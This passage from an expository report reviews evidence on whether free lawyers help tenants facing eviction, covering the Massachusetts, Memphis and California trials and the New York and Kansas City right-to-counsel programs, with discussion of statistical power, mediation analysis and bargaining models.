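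Here too, everyone first got some help, either at a clinic of 60 to 90 minutes or in a meeting with a staff lawyer. The control group could then use a lawyer-for-the-day program, whose lawyers represented tenants in hallway negotiations and mediation but did not file motions or speak in the courtroom. Of the tenants offered full representation, 82% took it, while about 7% of the control group found it elsewhere. Among control cases that reached court, tenants used the lawyer for the day in about 56%, a lower share than the researchers expected from people who had already sought help.

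Greiner and colleagues recorded an average of 12.4 hours of lawyer time per case in the group offered representation. They estimated an average of 1.7 hours in the control group, using assumptions that probably overstated that figure.

The results were nonetheless almost identical. Landlords ended up with the home in 67% of cases with an offer and 66% of cases without one. Tenants came out ahead by 1.8 months' rent with an offer and 1.6 months without. No other outcome showed a statistically significant difference. Landlords went on to sue 50% of the tenants who joined at the notice stage with an offer and 60% of those without one, but this subgroup was so small that chance could easily produce the gap. Tenants who had to leave got an average of 113 days to move with an offer and 82 without. This difference was not significant either, and it appeared mostly among tenants who would have had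 a long time to move anyway.

Using models that adjust for background differences between tenants, Greiner and colleagues estimated that the effect on possession was between 9 percentage points in the tenant's favor and 7 against. An unadjusted calculation from the two percentages gives a wider 95% interval, from about 13 points in the tenant's favor to 15 against. An effect as large as the District Court's is therefore very unlikely in this setting, but a moderate one is possible.

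Caspi and Rafkin (2024) point out in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* that neither Massachusetts trial had a pure control group. The Housing Court result could therefore mean that full representation did little or that limited help did a lot. Their report covers a later trial in Memphis that compared full representation with almost no help.

### Why the two results differ

The District Court offer raised tenants' chances of keeping the home by 28 percentage points, and the Housing Court offer lowered them by 1. Chance alone does not explain this 29-point difference well (95% interval roughly 7 to 51), because two trials of the same underlying effect would differ by that much only about one time in a hundred.

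The legal aid offices chose their clients differently. The District Court office sought tenants out and screened for cases where it could change the outcome. The Housing Court office waited for tenants to call, required them to come in, and did little screening. Tenants who called and came in may have been organized enough to do fairly well without a lawyer. Others may have had cases that no lawyer could win. The Housing Court office thought the lack of screening explained much of the result.

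Greiner and colleagues doubted this. They argued that if a lawyer could have changed some cases in the unscreened pool, the offered group should have done at least somewhat better, yet the two groups' results were nearly equal. But their trial was too small to provide strong evidence on that point. If a third of the Housing Court tenants would have benefited as much as the District Court tenants did, and the rest not at all, the average gain would be about 9 points, which is inside the plain interval and at the very edge of the modeled one. They added that if lawyers could help only a small fraction of applicants, the shortage of legal aid might be less acute than people think, which may be true but isn't evidence against the explanation.

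Another possibility is that the limited help was good enough. Clinics got answers filed in over 80% of the litigated cases, and a lawyer for the day could then negotiate at the point when most cases settled. If so, the cheaper program worked as well as the expensive one, and the roughly two-thirds of tenants who lost their homes did so because the facts and the law were against them. Greiner and colleagues took this possibility seriously and said it would be cause for celebration.

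They hesitated because of a comparison across the trials, which they admitted was risky. About a third of tenants in both Housing Court groups kept their homes, as did 38% of the District Court control group, most of whom had only had a clinic. District Court tenants offered full representation did much better. If a lawyer for the day were as good as the lawyers in the District Court trial, and the cases were similar, the Housing Court tenants should have done much better than they did. The argument fails if the Housing Court cases were weaker to begin with, and the lack of screening gives some reason to think they were.

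Most members of the District Court control group had attended a clinic, although J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, describes the group as having had no offer of limited help. The group did not have a lawyer for the day, but both trials still compare full representation with some lesser form of help, which was stronger in the Housing Court.

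The Housing Court was also unusual in that almost no dispute reached the judge until the parties had met a housing specialist, a court employee who ran what the court called mediation. These specialists investigated facts, answered legal questions, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If a case still didn't settle, the judge pressed the parties from the bench to settle. Of 137 cases that reached litigation, only seven had a hearing with evidence, and the judge made about one contested ruling for every four cases.

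A court employee who investigates the facts and explains the law could do some of a lawyer's work for a tenant who has none. The same employee could also push a represented tenant toward the usual deal and leave the lawyer little room to change it. Either effect would produce a null result, and the trial can't distinguish between them because nobody knows how many of these tenants should have kept their homes.

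Only one tenant in the Housing Court data had a judgment entered for never appearing, so absence does not explain most of the tenants' losses.

Greiner and colleagues gave the most attention to the lawyers' style. Their slides describe the District Court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the Housing Court lawyers as deal-brokers. Tenants offered a lawyer filed an average of 1.4 motions before judgment in the District Court and 0.18 in the Housing Court. They demanded a jury in 81% of District Court cases and 18% of Housing Court cases. A jury trial is hard to schedule, so demanding one puts pressure on the landlord. The Gotham and Zenith results fit the same pattern, since lawyers made a difference only where they could be assertive.

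Jury demands can't fully explain the results, because 74% of the District Court control group also made them. Greiner and colleagues suggest that a jury demand becomes a credible threat when a lawyer makes it. The Housing Court lawyers may also have had sound reasons to be accommodating. One judge heard nearly all of their cases, and a lawyer who annoyed that judge would soon be back with another client. As repeat players, the lawyers may have had less incentive to fight any single case.

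Landlords were also more likely to have lawyers in the District Court (about 90%) than in the Housing Court (57% to 63%). An unaided tenant therefore faced a smaller disadvantage in the Housing Court, but the control tenants there did no better than those in the District Court.

The two trials differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. A trial could separate some of them by drawing lots among screened and unscreened tenants in the same court, or by randomly assigning clients to lawyers with different styles. Client selection and the court's procedures seem at least as plausible as explanations as style. The style explanation is attractive in practice because a legal aid office could act on it without more money or a new court.

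### The dispute over California's Shriver trial

California's Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act, passed in 2009, funds lawyers for low-income people in certain civil cases, including evictions. Evaluators of the program randomly assigned some tenants to full representation. Collinson and colleagues, who studied New York City's program, describe the California trial as well powered with a precise null result, meaning that the estimate was close to zero and the sample was large enough to rule out effects that would matter. Caspi and Rafkin call the trial hard to interpret. They rate the two Massachusetts trials as the most informative of the four eviction trials before their own, although both are small and old.

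Both descriptions could be right, because precision depends on the number of cases and the spread of the results, while interpretation depends on what the two groups received and which outcome the researchers counted. If many control tenants also got help, a large trial could precisely measure the small effect of one more offer of help. A null result on whether tenants moved out could also miss a real difference in whether they left with a judgment on their record, as the gap between judgments and possession in the District Court trial suggests. The Shriver result is therefore evidence against the view that lawyers reliably keep tenants housed wherever a program provides them, but it is weaker evidence that a tenant with a lawyer fares no better than a tenant with no help at all.

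### What a trial of under 200 cases can miss

| Trial | Setting and sample | Comparison | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and Teitelbaum, 1972 | Two juvenile courts | Offer of a lawyer vs. no help | Delinquency rate fell from 56% to 40% in Zenith; no discernible effect in Gotham | Differences between the courts were not random |
| Seron and colleagues, 2001 | 268 tenants, Manhattan | Offer of a lawyer vs. no offer | Judgments against 22% with a lawyer and 51% without, as usually quoted | Left out tenants who never came to court |
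| Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012 | About 200 unemployment claimants, Massachusetts | Clinic's offer vs. no offer | No significant gain; about two weeks' delay | Many controls found lawyers elsewhere |
| District Court, 2013 | 129 tenants, Massachusetts | Full representation vs. clinic | Landlord got the home in 34% vs. 62% | Office had selected cases it expected to change |
| Housing Court, 2012 | 184 occupants, Massachusetts | Full representation vs. clinic and lawyer for the day | Landlord got the home in 67% vs. 66% | Too small to detect a moderate effect |
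| Shriver, 2010s | Tenants in California | Full representation vs. no such assignment | Null result | Researchers disagree about what it measures |

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of tenants who lose their homes without and with the offer, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

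$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Suppose 66% of tenants lose their homes without the offer, as in the Housing Court, and the offer would lower that to 56%. The bracket is then about 0.47, and the formula gives 369 cases per group, or nearly 740 in all. Detecting a 20-point drop takes about 186 cases in all, and detecting a 28-point drop takes 92. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

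With 184 cases, the Housing Court trial could detect a 20-point effect, but it had only about a 28% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, equivalent to lawyers saving 10 homes in every 100.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do detect. In a trial the size of the Housing Court's, a difference must be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 10 points, every significant result in the tenants' favor would overstate it by at least 40%. The District Court trial's 28-point estimate comfortably exceeded its threshold of about 17 points, but the true effect may well have been smaller.

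Incomplete take-up makes effects even harder to detect. If the offer of a lawyer raises the share of people who have one by only 40 percentage points, as in the hypothetical unemployment trial, the effect of the offer is 0.4 times the effect of using a lawyer, and researchers need about six times as many cases to detect it.

Greiner and colleagues knew that their design could detect only large effects and defended it anyway. They argued that because legal aid offices turn away so many people, an expensive service may not deserve the money unless it has a large advantage over a cheap one. An offer of full representation used 10.7 more hours of lawyer time per case than a referral to the lawyer for the day. If it saved 10 more homes in every 100 cases, each additional home would take about 107 hours. A legal aid office might reasonably spend those hours on limited help for dozens of other tenants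 if that help works, but neither Massachusetts trial compared limited help with no help.

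## The Memphis trial of lawyers for tenants

In Memphis, Tennessee, Caspi and Rafkin compared full representation with almost no help. Between March 2022 and November 2023, they used lotteries to decide which tenants facing eviction would be offered a free lawyer. Their sample of 1,140 tenants is about six times the size of the larger Massachusetts trial's. A public program that paid tenants' overdue rent shut down partway through, so the trial also shows what lawyers achieved with and without that money available.

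Tennessee law gives tenants few defenses against eviction beyond objecting to a faulty notice, and many leases waive the right to notice. A landlord can evict over any amount of unpaid rent. The hypothetical tenant with the broken heating could raise the problem as a defense in Memphis only if she had told the landlord about it before she stopped paying. The earlier eviction trials took place in New York, Massachusetts and California, where the law presumes that a landlord is retaliating if he tries to evict a tenant within six months of, for example, her reporting a code violation. If lawyers help mainly by raising defenses that tenants would miss, they should make little difference in Memphis.

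### The lottery

The Works, a Memphis housing nonprofit, ran the program with two staff lawyers and 14 outside lawyers. The outside lawyers mostly practiced in other fields, such as estates or personal injury, and received brief training in eviction cases. The Works mailed postcards to every address in the county with an eviction filing and took applications online. Tenants could enter the lottery if their eviction case had been filed, their hearing was not too soon, and they did not have a lawyer from the rental assistance program.

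Caspi and Rafkin count 307 tenants whom the first lottery selected for a lawyer and 833 controls. The Works (2025), in *Right to Counsel: A Memphis Pilot Program*, instead reports 2,631 applicants, of whom 960 were eligible and 337 were selected. The Works may have judged eligibility later, since some lottery winners turned out not to qualify.

The controls received an email with generic information about their rights in court. About 200 other tenants who lost the lottery were offered a session with a social worker or law student, who coached them but did not go to court. Caspi and Rafkin left this group out of their main comparison and found very similar results when they included it. They found court records for 98% of the sample, so tenants who moved away did not drop out of the main results.

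These tenants had all learned of the program and applied, whereas many tenants never respond to a lawsuit. In a later survey, 88% of respondents with a judgment against them said they had gone to court. The survey reached a minority of the sample, and people may misreport, but most of these tenants do not seem to have lost because they missed court. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a lawyer would affect tenants who would otherwise default.

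### Results over 180 days

The offer raised the share of tenants with a lawyer from the program by 61 percentage points. Within 180 days of the filing, courts had entered eviction judgments against 61.0% of the control group, and the offer lowered that rate by 13.9 points. Dividing 13.9 by 0.61 implies that using a program lawyer lowered the rate by about 23 points. Caspi and Rafkin's estimate is slightly different, at 22.5 points, because they adjust for background traits separately in each calculation. Its standard error of 4.9 points gives a 95% interval from about 13 to 32 points.

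Having a lawyer also reduced the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, from $2,311 in the control group. With a lawyer, the share of cases that the landlord dropped or the parties settled rose by 17.4 percentage points, from 32%. By chance, tenants offered a lawyer through the lottery owed $358 less on average when they applied than the controls did. That difference may have contributed to the drop in court-ordered payments, although a joint test of all background traits found no more imbalance than chance would produce.

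The lawyers' experience made some difference. Clients of the two staff lawyers, who regularly handled evictions, were somewhat less likely than clients of the outside lawyers to have a judgment against them, though chance could explain that gap. The staff lawyers also obtained significantly more continuances (postponements). The Works assigned lawyers by availability rather than by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.

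### After the rent money ended

The rental assistance program had about $100 million in federal pandemic money and typically paid a tenant's back rent plus at least a month of future rent. It stopped taking applications at the end of August 2022 and stopped paying on December 31. Caspi and Rafkin split the sample at that date. The table shows the effect of having a lawyer in each period, with standard errors in parentheses.

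| Outcome | With rental assistance (674 tenants) | Without it (466 tenants) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment within 30 days | −39.0 points (6.3) | −18.6 points (7.2) |
| Judgment within 180 days | −36.6 points (6.9) | −8.0 points (6.9) |
| Judgment debt | −$1,795 (367) | −$639 (484) |
| Case dropped or settled | +26.2 points (6.9) | +9.4 points (6.5) |
| Order for the sheriff to remove the tenant | −36.6 points (6.4) | −0.9 points (7.1) |
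| Continuance | +33.1 points (6.6) | +37.9 points (6.5) |

After the money ended, lawyers still delayed judgments, but most of the tenants they helped in the first month had lost by the sixth. By Caspi and Rafkin's measure, a lawyer then gave tenants about 21 more days in their homes, compared with 63 while the money lasted.

The estimated reduction of 8.0 points is too imprecise to show that lawyers had no effect. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 5. With a standard error of 6.9, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 19 points or larger, and less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The evidence that lawyers became less effective is stronger, because the estimates for the two periods differ by 28.7 points (standard error 9.7), and chance alone would produce a gap that large about three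 times in a thousand.

These figures come from the October 2024 version of the study, which was still a working paper in May 2026. Caspi gave somewhat larger numbers for the first period in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a Proof Over Precedent podcast interview with Greiner, who ran the Massachusetts trials. He said that 63% of tenants without an offer had a judgment against them, compared with 20% of those who had a lawyer. The offer lowered the rate by 24 percentage points by his account, and by 21 in the 2024 version. For the second period, he again described a delay but no difference at 180 days.

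### Whether the money explains the change

The lottery did not decide when rental assistance ended, so something else might have changed around the same time. Caspi and Rafkin first checked whether lawyers had helped tenants get the assistance. While the program was paying, the offer of a lawyer raised the share of tenants who received assistance by 23.8 percentage points. This result is the best evidence for their explanation because it compares groups that the lottery created.

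They then estimated how much of the lawyers' early effect came through the payments, a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form, it uses the equation

$$y_i = \beta_1\,\text{Offer}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Aid}_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if tenant $i$ had an eviction judgment and 0 otherwise, and the next two terms indicate whether the tenant was offered a lawyer and whether rental assistance was paid. Leaving out the rental assistance term gives the total effect of the offer, while including it gives the part of that effect that the payments don't explain.

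In this calculation, the offer of a lawyer lowered judgments by 20.8 points before the program closed and 4.2 points afterward. Adding the aid term reduced the earlier effect to 13.9 points, closing 41% of the gap between the periods. When Caspi and Rafkin let the effect of aid vary with its timing and with the offer, the earlier effect fell to 8.8 points, closing 72% of the gap. In the 2026 interview, Rafkin put the share at about half.

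The method assumes that, among tenants with the same offer, those who received aid would have had the same results without it as those who didn't receive it. That is doubtful. Applicants often needed their landlord to supply the lease and the rent ledger, and Rafkin said in the interview that, outside the trial, tenants on good terms with their landlords were more likely to complete the process. Such tenants may have been less likely to lose in court even without aid, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of the money.

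Caspi and Rafkin tried to get around this problem by using the program's backlogs. Some tenants happened to apply for a lawyer in weeks when few applicants were getting rental assistance, and others in weeks when many were. Using only that variation, they attributed a somewhat larger share of the lawyers' effect to the money. This test fails if the backlogs coincided with other changes that affected judgments. They also found that the offer of a lawyer reduced judgments most in the demographic groups where it increased aid the most.

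Caspi and Rafkin found less support for other explanations of the gap between the periods. The gap grew when they reweighted the later applicants to resemble the earlier ones. The lawyers obtained continuances about as often as before, so they had not stopped trying, and Memphis made no other major change to its eviction policy at the time. But aid did not explain everything, since controlling for it hardly changed the effect on judgment debts.

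According to The Works, 327 applicants could not enter the lottery for a lawyer because they already had approval for rental assistance. This restriction ended when the assistance program stopped taking applications. The early lottery may therefore have included more tenants who still needed help getting the money, for whom a lawyer was especially useful. If so, a program open to every tenant would have had a smaller effect, even with rental assistance available.

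Caspi and Rafkin planned this analysis before the payments stopped. They registered it in December 2022, nine months after the lotteries began. *The Effects of Legal Assistance on Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin 2023), an updated registration, added a further group of outcomes before the follow-up survey started. They also disclosed close ties to the program. A grant to The Works from the rental assistance program paid for Rafkin's tuition and release from teaching, and Rafkin's partner directed rental assistance and housing policy at The Works for part of the study. The data agreement gave the researchers full editorial control. The main results rest on a lottery and court records, which leave little room for a researcher's preferences. The mediation analysis involves more judgment, and its results favor the policy that The Works helped to run.

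### Money, lawyers or both

The trial does not show that rental assistance would have worked without lawyers. Caspi and Rafkin cite other research, including some of Rafkin's own, which found that rental assistance alone had only small effects on evictions. Continuances gave the money time to arrive, and Caspi and Rafkin suggest that a lawyer could also use it to bargain, by offering a landlord faster payment for dropping the case.

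Brodie and Bowman (2023) argue that courts should divert nonpayment cases to rental assistance programs, where advocates who are not lawyers would help get the money paid. Lawyers could then concentrate on cases with disputed facts or new questions of law. The Memphis results support the emphasis on money but leave open who needs to deliver it. The coaching sessions did not appear to be enough, but the group was small and many tenants got the call long after their case had ended. In the Proof Over Precedent interview, Caspi accepted that limited help with requesting a continuance might replace some of what the lawyers did. A trial that randomly assigned both rent money and different kinds of helper could settle who is needed.

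Rental assistance may also help explain why earlier trials disagreed. The lawyers in the 1990s Manhattan trial, which found a large benefit, could also obtain rent money for their clients. Rafkin said the availability of such money accounts for a little over half of the variation across eviction studies. That figure is suggestive at most, because there are only a handful of studies and they also differed in law, courts and clients. Greiner proposed, and Caspi agreed, that stronger legal defenses might serve the same purpose as money, since either one gives a lawyer something to use.

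A judgment against a Memphis tenant who had a lawyer was not necessarily wrong. More than 90% of applicants said they were behind on rent, and under Tennessee law most of them had no defense to nonpayment. Nobody reviewed the files to find out how many had a valid defense.

### Outside options and bargaining power

Caspi and Rafkin interpret their results with Nash bargaining, a standard economic model of how two parties reach a deal. Each party has an outside option, which is what it would get if they made no deal and the case went ahead. Let $L$ be the landlord's outside option, $T$ the tenant's, and $V$ the combined value of a deal to both of them. They settle only if

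$$V > L + T$$

The difference, $V - L - T$, is the surplus from settling. The tenant gets $T + b(V - L - T)$ and the landlord gets the rest. The number $b$, between 0 and 1, is the tenant's bargaining power. It affects how the parties split the surplus but not whether there is one.

Suppose an eviction would make the landlord $1,000 better off and the tenant $800 worse off than if she stayed and paid nothing. She would pay up to $800 to stay and he wants at least $1,000, so they go to court. A lawyer who only bargains better can't change that. Now suppose a rental assistance program will pay the landlord $2,000 if he drops the case. Settling then creates a surplus of $1,800 over eviction, so they settle. If $b$, the tenant's share of the surplus, is one-half, the landlord ends up with $1,900 and the tenant with $100. If a lawyer raises $b$ to three-quarters, they end up with $1,450 and $550.

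Delay has a weaker effect in this model. If a continuance costs the landlord $300 in lost rent and gives the tenant $300 worth of extra housing, he will accept less to drop the case, but she will also pay less to avoid eviction. The sum of their outside options stays the same, and so does the decision to go to court. This could explain why lawyers in the second period kept winning continuances but prevented few judgments.

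Judgments fell while the money lasted, which in this model means that lawyers did more than improve the tenants' bargaining power. Caspi and Rafkin conclude that lawyers work best when they improve tenants' outside options by bringing in resources. In the simple formula above, though, money paid to the landlord for dropping the case is easier to understand as an increase in $V$, because a better outside option for the tenant alone would make a deal less likely. Either way, the lawyers prevented judgments by changing what the parties had to bargain over. The effects were small after the money ended, which suggests that lawyers did little to weaken the landlords' outside options, though those estimates are imprecise.

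Another assumption of the model is that the parties will make any deal that benefits both. In *Eviction as Bargaining Failure*, Rafkin (2024) tested that assumption with 1,808 tenants and 371 landlords in Memphis and found that 24% of the tenants and 15% of the landlords were hostile enough to give up money. Where hostility or a mistaken belief blocks a deal, a lawyer might bring about a settlement just by acting as a go-between. In that case, a change in the number of judgments would not prove that anyone's outside option had changed.

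Delaying evictions also has a cost, and landlords bear most of it. Maas's *Can Policy Interventions Reduce Evictions?* summarizes a simulation in which legal aid slows evictions. The median tenant whose eviction was delayed stayed four more months, and only 12% of these tenants would have paid rent in at least 10 of the next 12 months.

### Outcomes outside court

Court records do not show whether lawyers won better settlements or kept people in their homes, so Caspi and Rafkin surveyed tenants four to six months after they applied. They reached 439, or 39% of those they contacted. Lawyers had small and statistically insignificant effects on moving, informal evictions, attempts to bargain and payments to landlords. These results give no sign that lawyers increased tenants' bargaining power or that landlords replaced court evictions with informal ones. But tenants offered a lawyer were more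 likely to respond than controls, and tenants with a judgment were less likely to respond than those without one, so Caspi and Rafkin call the estimates suggestive.

The survey is more useful for showing how eviction judgments relate to what happened to tenants. Of the respondents with a judgment, 66% had moved, so about a third were still in their homes. Another 71 respondents had no judgment but said their landlord had evicted them anyway. Of these, 24% had stayed in a homeless shelter, compared with 20% of those with a judgment.

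### What tenants thought a lawyer was worth

After rental assistance ended, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and amounts of cash from $100 to $1,000. Each tenant had a small chance of receiving what she chose, which gave her a reason to answer honestly. On average, tenants valued a lawyer at $691, and 42% chose a lawyer over $1,000, although applicants' average income was about $1,400 a month.

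Caspi and Rafkin tested whether the tenants had misunderstood the exercise. Tenants valued an iPad at only $108 on average under the same method, so they weren't simply refusing cash. They expected lawyers to prevent more judgments than the trial found in that period, but the average value they placed on a lawyer stayed above $600 after adjusting for this and for inattention. When asked what they wanted from a lawyer, 63% mentioned less stress, 56% help with negotiating and 39% fighting the eviction. One tenant who used a wheelchair expected to lose his home whatever his lawyer did, but the delay gave him time to find an accessible apartment, and he said he preferred that to $1,000.

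A conventional cost-benefit calculation would miss most of the value tenants place on a lawyer. Caspi and Rafkin valued a lawyer at $75 per tenant when they counted only the effect of evictions on earnings over two years. A lawyer cost about $260 after small savings on public services, so each public dollar produced about 30 cents of benefit by that measure and $2.70 by the tenants' own valuation. Neither figure includes losses to landlords or the higher rents that Collinson and colleagues found after New York City introduced free lawyers.

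The favorable figure also depends on unusually cheap lawyers. The Works paid outside lawyers $250 to $325 a case, and some firms never collected their fees. The Legal Services Corporation's estimate is $2,000 to $2,500 a case. At that price, the average tenant would be better off with that amount in cash, unless the 42% who turned down $1,000 valued a lawyer at more than about $4,000 on average, or a better-paid lawyer achieved more.

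## Citywide programs of free lawyers for tenants

Most tenants in the randomized trials had asked for help, but a right-to-counsel program offers a free lawyer to every eligible tenant in a city or state. At that scale, many tenants may never take up the offer, and judges and landlords may change how they act.

In August 2017, New York City passed the country's first law providing free lawyers for tenants. It entitles tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty guideline to full representation, and all other tenants to a single consultation (Cassidy and Currie, 2022, *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*). The city's budget for tenants' legal services rose from $6 million in fiscal year 2013 to $113 million in 2020.

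### Comparing a city with its neighbors

Cities do not choose by lottery who gets a lawyer, so researchers look for places that resemble the city but have no program. Kansas City, Missouri, is the simplest case. Since June 2022 it has promised a free lawyer to every tenant facing eviction, whatever the tenant's income. The suburbs of Grandview and Raytown, which Kansas City almost surrounds, are in the same county and have no program. Wang, McMurtry and Han, in *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, report how many eviction judgments courts entered per 100 cases filed:

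| | January 2018 to November 2021 | June 2022 to May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | 60.7 | 50.9 | −9.8 |
| Grandview and Raytown | 59.8 | 51.8 | −8.0 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the program with a drop of almost 10 points. But judgments fell by 8 points in the suburbs too, so most of the drop probably had other causes. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

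$$(50.9 - 60.7) - (51.8 - 59.8) = -1.8$$

The result measures the program's effect only if the two judgment rates would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the rates moved in parallel before it began. The method also assumes that the program did not affect the suburbs, that nothing else changed in one place but not the other, and that landlords did not start filing different kinds of cases.

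Wang and colleagues found that trends before the program were close enough to parallel for default judgments and, by a smaller margin, for eviction judgments, but not for the number of filings, the share of tenants with lawyers or the length of cases. After adjusting for the month of filing, they estimate that the program lowered eviction judgments by 2.2 percentage points and default judgments by 0.8 points. The raw default rates imply a drop of 4.1 points, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why this differs from their adjusted estimate.

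They call both effects statistically significant, but the standard error they report for eviction judgments, 0.05 points, is implausibly small. Only about 4,200 of the cases came from the suburbs, and chance variation alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. A 95% interval would then run from a drop of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the program may have had no effect on eviction judgments.

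The estimate could also be too low, because the program may have helped tenants in the suburbs. Missouri requires landlords in nonpayment cases to attach the lease and the payment ledger. Legal aid lawyers told Wang and colleagues that judges throughout the county rarely enforced this rule before the program, but now often dismiss a case promptly if the lease is missing and the tenant points it out. The lawyers credited the training judges received after the new law. If they are right, the program improved enforcement of a rule that also protects tenants without lawyers, and the comparison with the suburbs does not capture that benefit. But the program may also have drawn scarce lawyers away from the suburbs, which would make it look more effective than it was.

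### New York's staggered start

New York introduced its program by ZIP code, starting with ten that an earlier program had served and adding about five a year. The city picked places with many eviction cases and other signs of need, so comparing them directly with the rest of the city would be misleading. Because the start dates were staggered, researchers can instead follow each ZIP code before and after lawyers arrive, and use ZIP codes still waiting for the program to estimate what would have happened without it. A single citywide event is unlikely to explain a change that appears in different ZIP codes at different times, as the program reaches each one.

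Cassidy and Currie applied this approach to 727,703 eviction cases filed between January 2016 and mid-June 2019, when a new state tenant law took effect. The program did not always start on schedule. In the Bronx, about 5% of tenants had lawyers in January 2016, and the share in the first ZIP codes reached about 25% by April 2017. In parts of Brooklyn and Queens, representation never jumped as expected. Cassidy and Currie therefore counted the program as starting in the month when representation began to climb sharply.

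The researchers then treated the program's arrival like the offer of a lawyer in a randomized trial and estimated the effect of a lawyer on tenants who had one because of the program. Collinson and colleagues, drawing on the 2023 version of the study, report that the program raised the share of tenants with a lawyer by 12.4 percentage points. Having a lawyer lowered the chance of an eviction order by 32.1 points and lengthened the case by 85 days. Across all cases in the covered ZIP codes, the program therefore lowered the rate of eviction orders by about 4 points (0.124 × 32.1).

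As in a trial, this calculation assumes that the program changed results only by giving tenants lawyers. Dividing by 0.124 magnifies any other effect about eightfold. A general change in judges' behavior is less of a concern here than in Kansas City. Each borough's court hears cases from ZIP codes with and without the program, so such a change would largely cancel out in the comparison.

One of Cassidy and Currie's checks supports their interpretation. In its early years the program served very few tenants in public housing, even in the chosen ZIP codes, and they found no statistically significant effects for public housing tenants. If something else about these neighborhoods had improved tenants' results, those in public housing might have benefited too.

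Cassidy and Currie also found smaller money judgments against tenants with lawyers. Their evidence on evictions carried out by city marshals is weaker: it is only suggestive for the city as a whole, but statistically significant in poorer areas and those with more non-citizens. Ellen, O'Regan and colleagues (2021) examined the same roll-out in *Do Lawyers Matter?*, using records going back to 2010. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that study, representation rose in the covered ZIP codes and a smaller share of filings ended with a marshal's eviction.

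### Why New York's estimate exceeds most trial results

The 32-point reduction is larger than the 23-point reduction in Memphis, and effects were near zero in the trials in the Massachusetts Housing Court and California. Collinson and colleagues suggest that the results vary because the programs differed and because people who join a trial may differ from those who use a public program.

Program design probably explains part of the gap. In Massachusetts the control groups had already received limited help, whereas most of New York's comparison tenants had no lawyer. New York's lawyers also worked for nonprofits that specialize in this kind of case and could handle everything from the first hearing to an appeal.

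The tenants also differed. New York court staff screen tenants at their first appearance and immediately refer them to a lawyer, so the program reaches people who would never have looked for one. Tenants who apply to join a study may be better able to cope without a lawyer. Neither route reaches many of the tenants who ignore their case.

Local law gives tenants' lawyers in New York more ways to prevent an eviction. About half of the city's rental apartments are rent-controlled or rent-stabilized, and a landlord can evict a rent-stabilized tenant only on limited grounds. A nonpayment case ends automatically when the tenant pays what she owes, so an extra 85 days may let her keep her home if she can find the money. In Memphis, by contrast, postponements did little to prevent judgments once rental assistance had run out.

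The 1990s Manhattan trial also found a large difference in New York's housing court, which somewhat supports the explanation based on local conditions. Kansas City's results are too uncertain to settle the matter. Dividing the 2.2-point drop in judgments by the 14-point rise in representation implies that having a lawyer lowers a tenant's chance of a judgment by about 16 points, but the range of uncertainty includes both zero and New York's estimate.

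### Success rates without a comparison group

Judging how well a program prevents displacement requires comparing its clients with similar tenants who had no lawyer, using the same measure for both. Suppose a program reports that 80% of the tenants it represented avoided displacement. In New York in 2019, landlords filed 171,539 eviction petitions and marshals carried out 16,996 evictions, about one for every ten petitions. If "displacement" means removal by a marshal, about 90% of all tenants with a case avoided it, so the program would be doing worse than average. If it means moving out for any reason, 80% might be an excellent result.

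Even an average for other tenants would be a poor comparison, because a program's clients are a selected group. They have at least made contact with the program, and some programs choose their cases.

Citywide totals can mislead in the same way. Cassidy and Currie note that New York's Office of Civil Justice, which runs the program, considers it very successful, and that evictions by marshals fell 41% between 2013 and 2019. But the program became law only in 2017, and evictions had been falling since 2011 in ZIP codes with and without it. Eviction filings also fell by about 30% from 2013 to 2019, which would have reduced evictions even if tenants had fared no better in court.

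### Why many tenants still have no lawyer

After two years of Kansas City's program, only 20% of tenants facing eviction had lawyers. One reason was a shortage of lawyers, who each take two to four new cases a week. One legal aid organization estimated that it had turned away nearly 30% of requests since 2023, and it had stopped staffing an information table at the courthouse.

Washington State passed the first statewide right-to-counsel law in 2021, for tenants with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. In his dissertation, *From Policy to Practice*, von Geldern (2026) cites studies in Washington and New York City that found only about half of tenants got free lawyers after the programs began. Some of the others may have earned too much to qualify, and many had lost their cases before the program could reach them.

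A tenant facing eviction in Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, first receives a summons. State law requires it to mention the possibility of a free lawyer, in a paragraph that lists four phone numbers and three websites. She typically has seven days to respond in writing. If she responds, the court usually schedules a preliminary hearing, where she learns whether she qualifies for a lawyer. About a quarter of tenants receive an eviction judgment because they never respond, and about 15% because they miss the hearing.

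Legal aid offices can do little about the first deadline. Most landlords in the county deliver the summons before they file the case, so the deadline has usually passed by the time a public record exists.

The tenant therefore has to act before she has a lawyer. In *No Right to Counsel*, von Geldern and Martin (2025) studied 970 Washington cases and found that a written response strongly predicted having a lawyer. Two local rules meant to prevent default judgments were associated with fewer defaults but no measurable increase in representation. For the dissertation, von Geldern interviewed 23 tenants who had eviction judgments against them before they reached legal aid. They described confusion about the process, difficulty meeting its requirements, and fear or shame. Most of these barriers came from the eviction process rather than from the program that offered lawyers.

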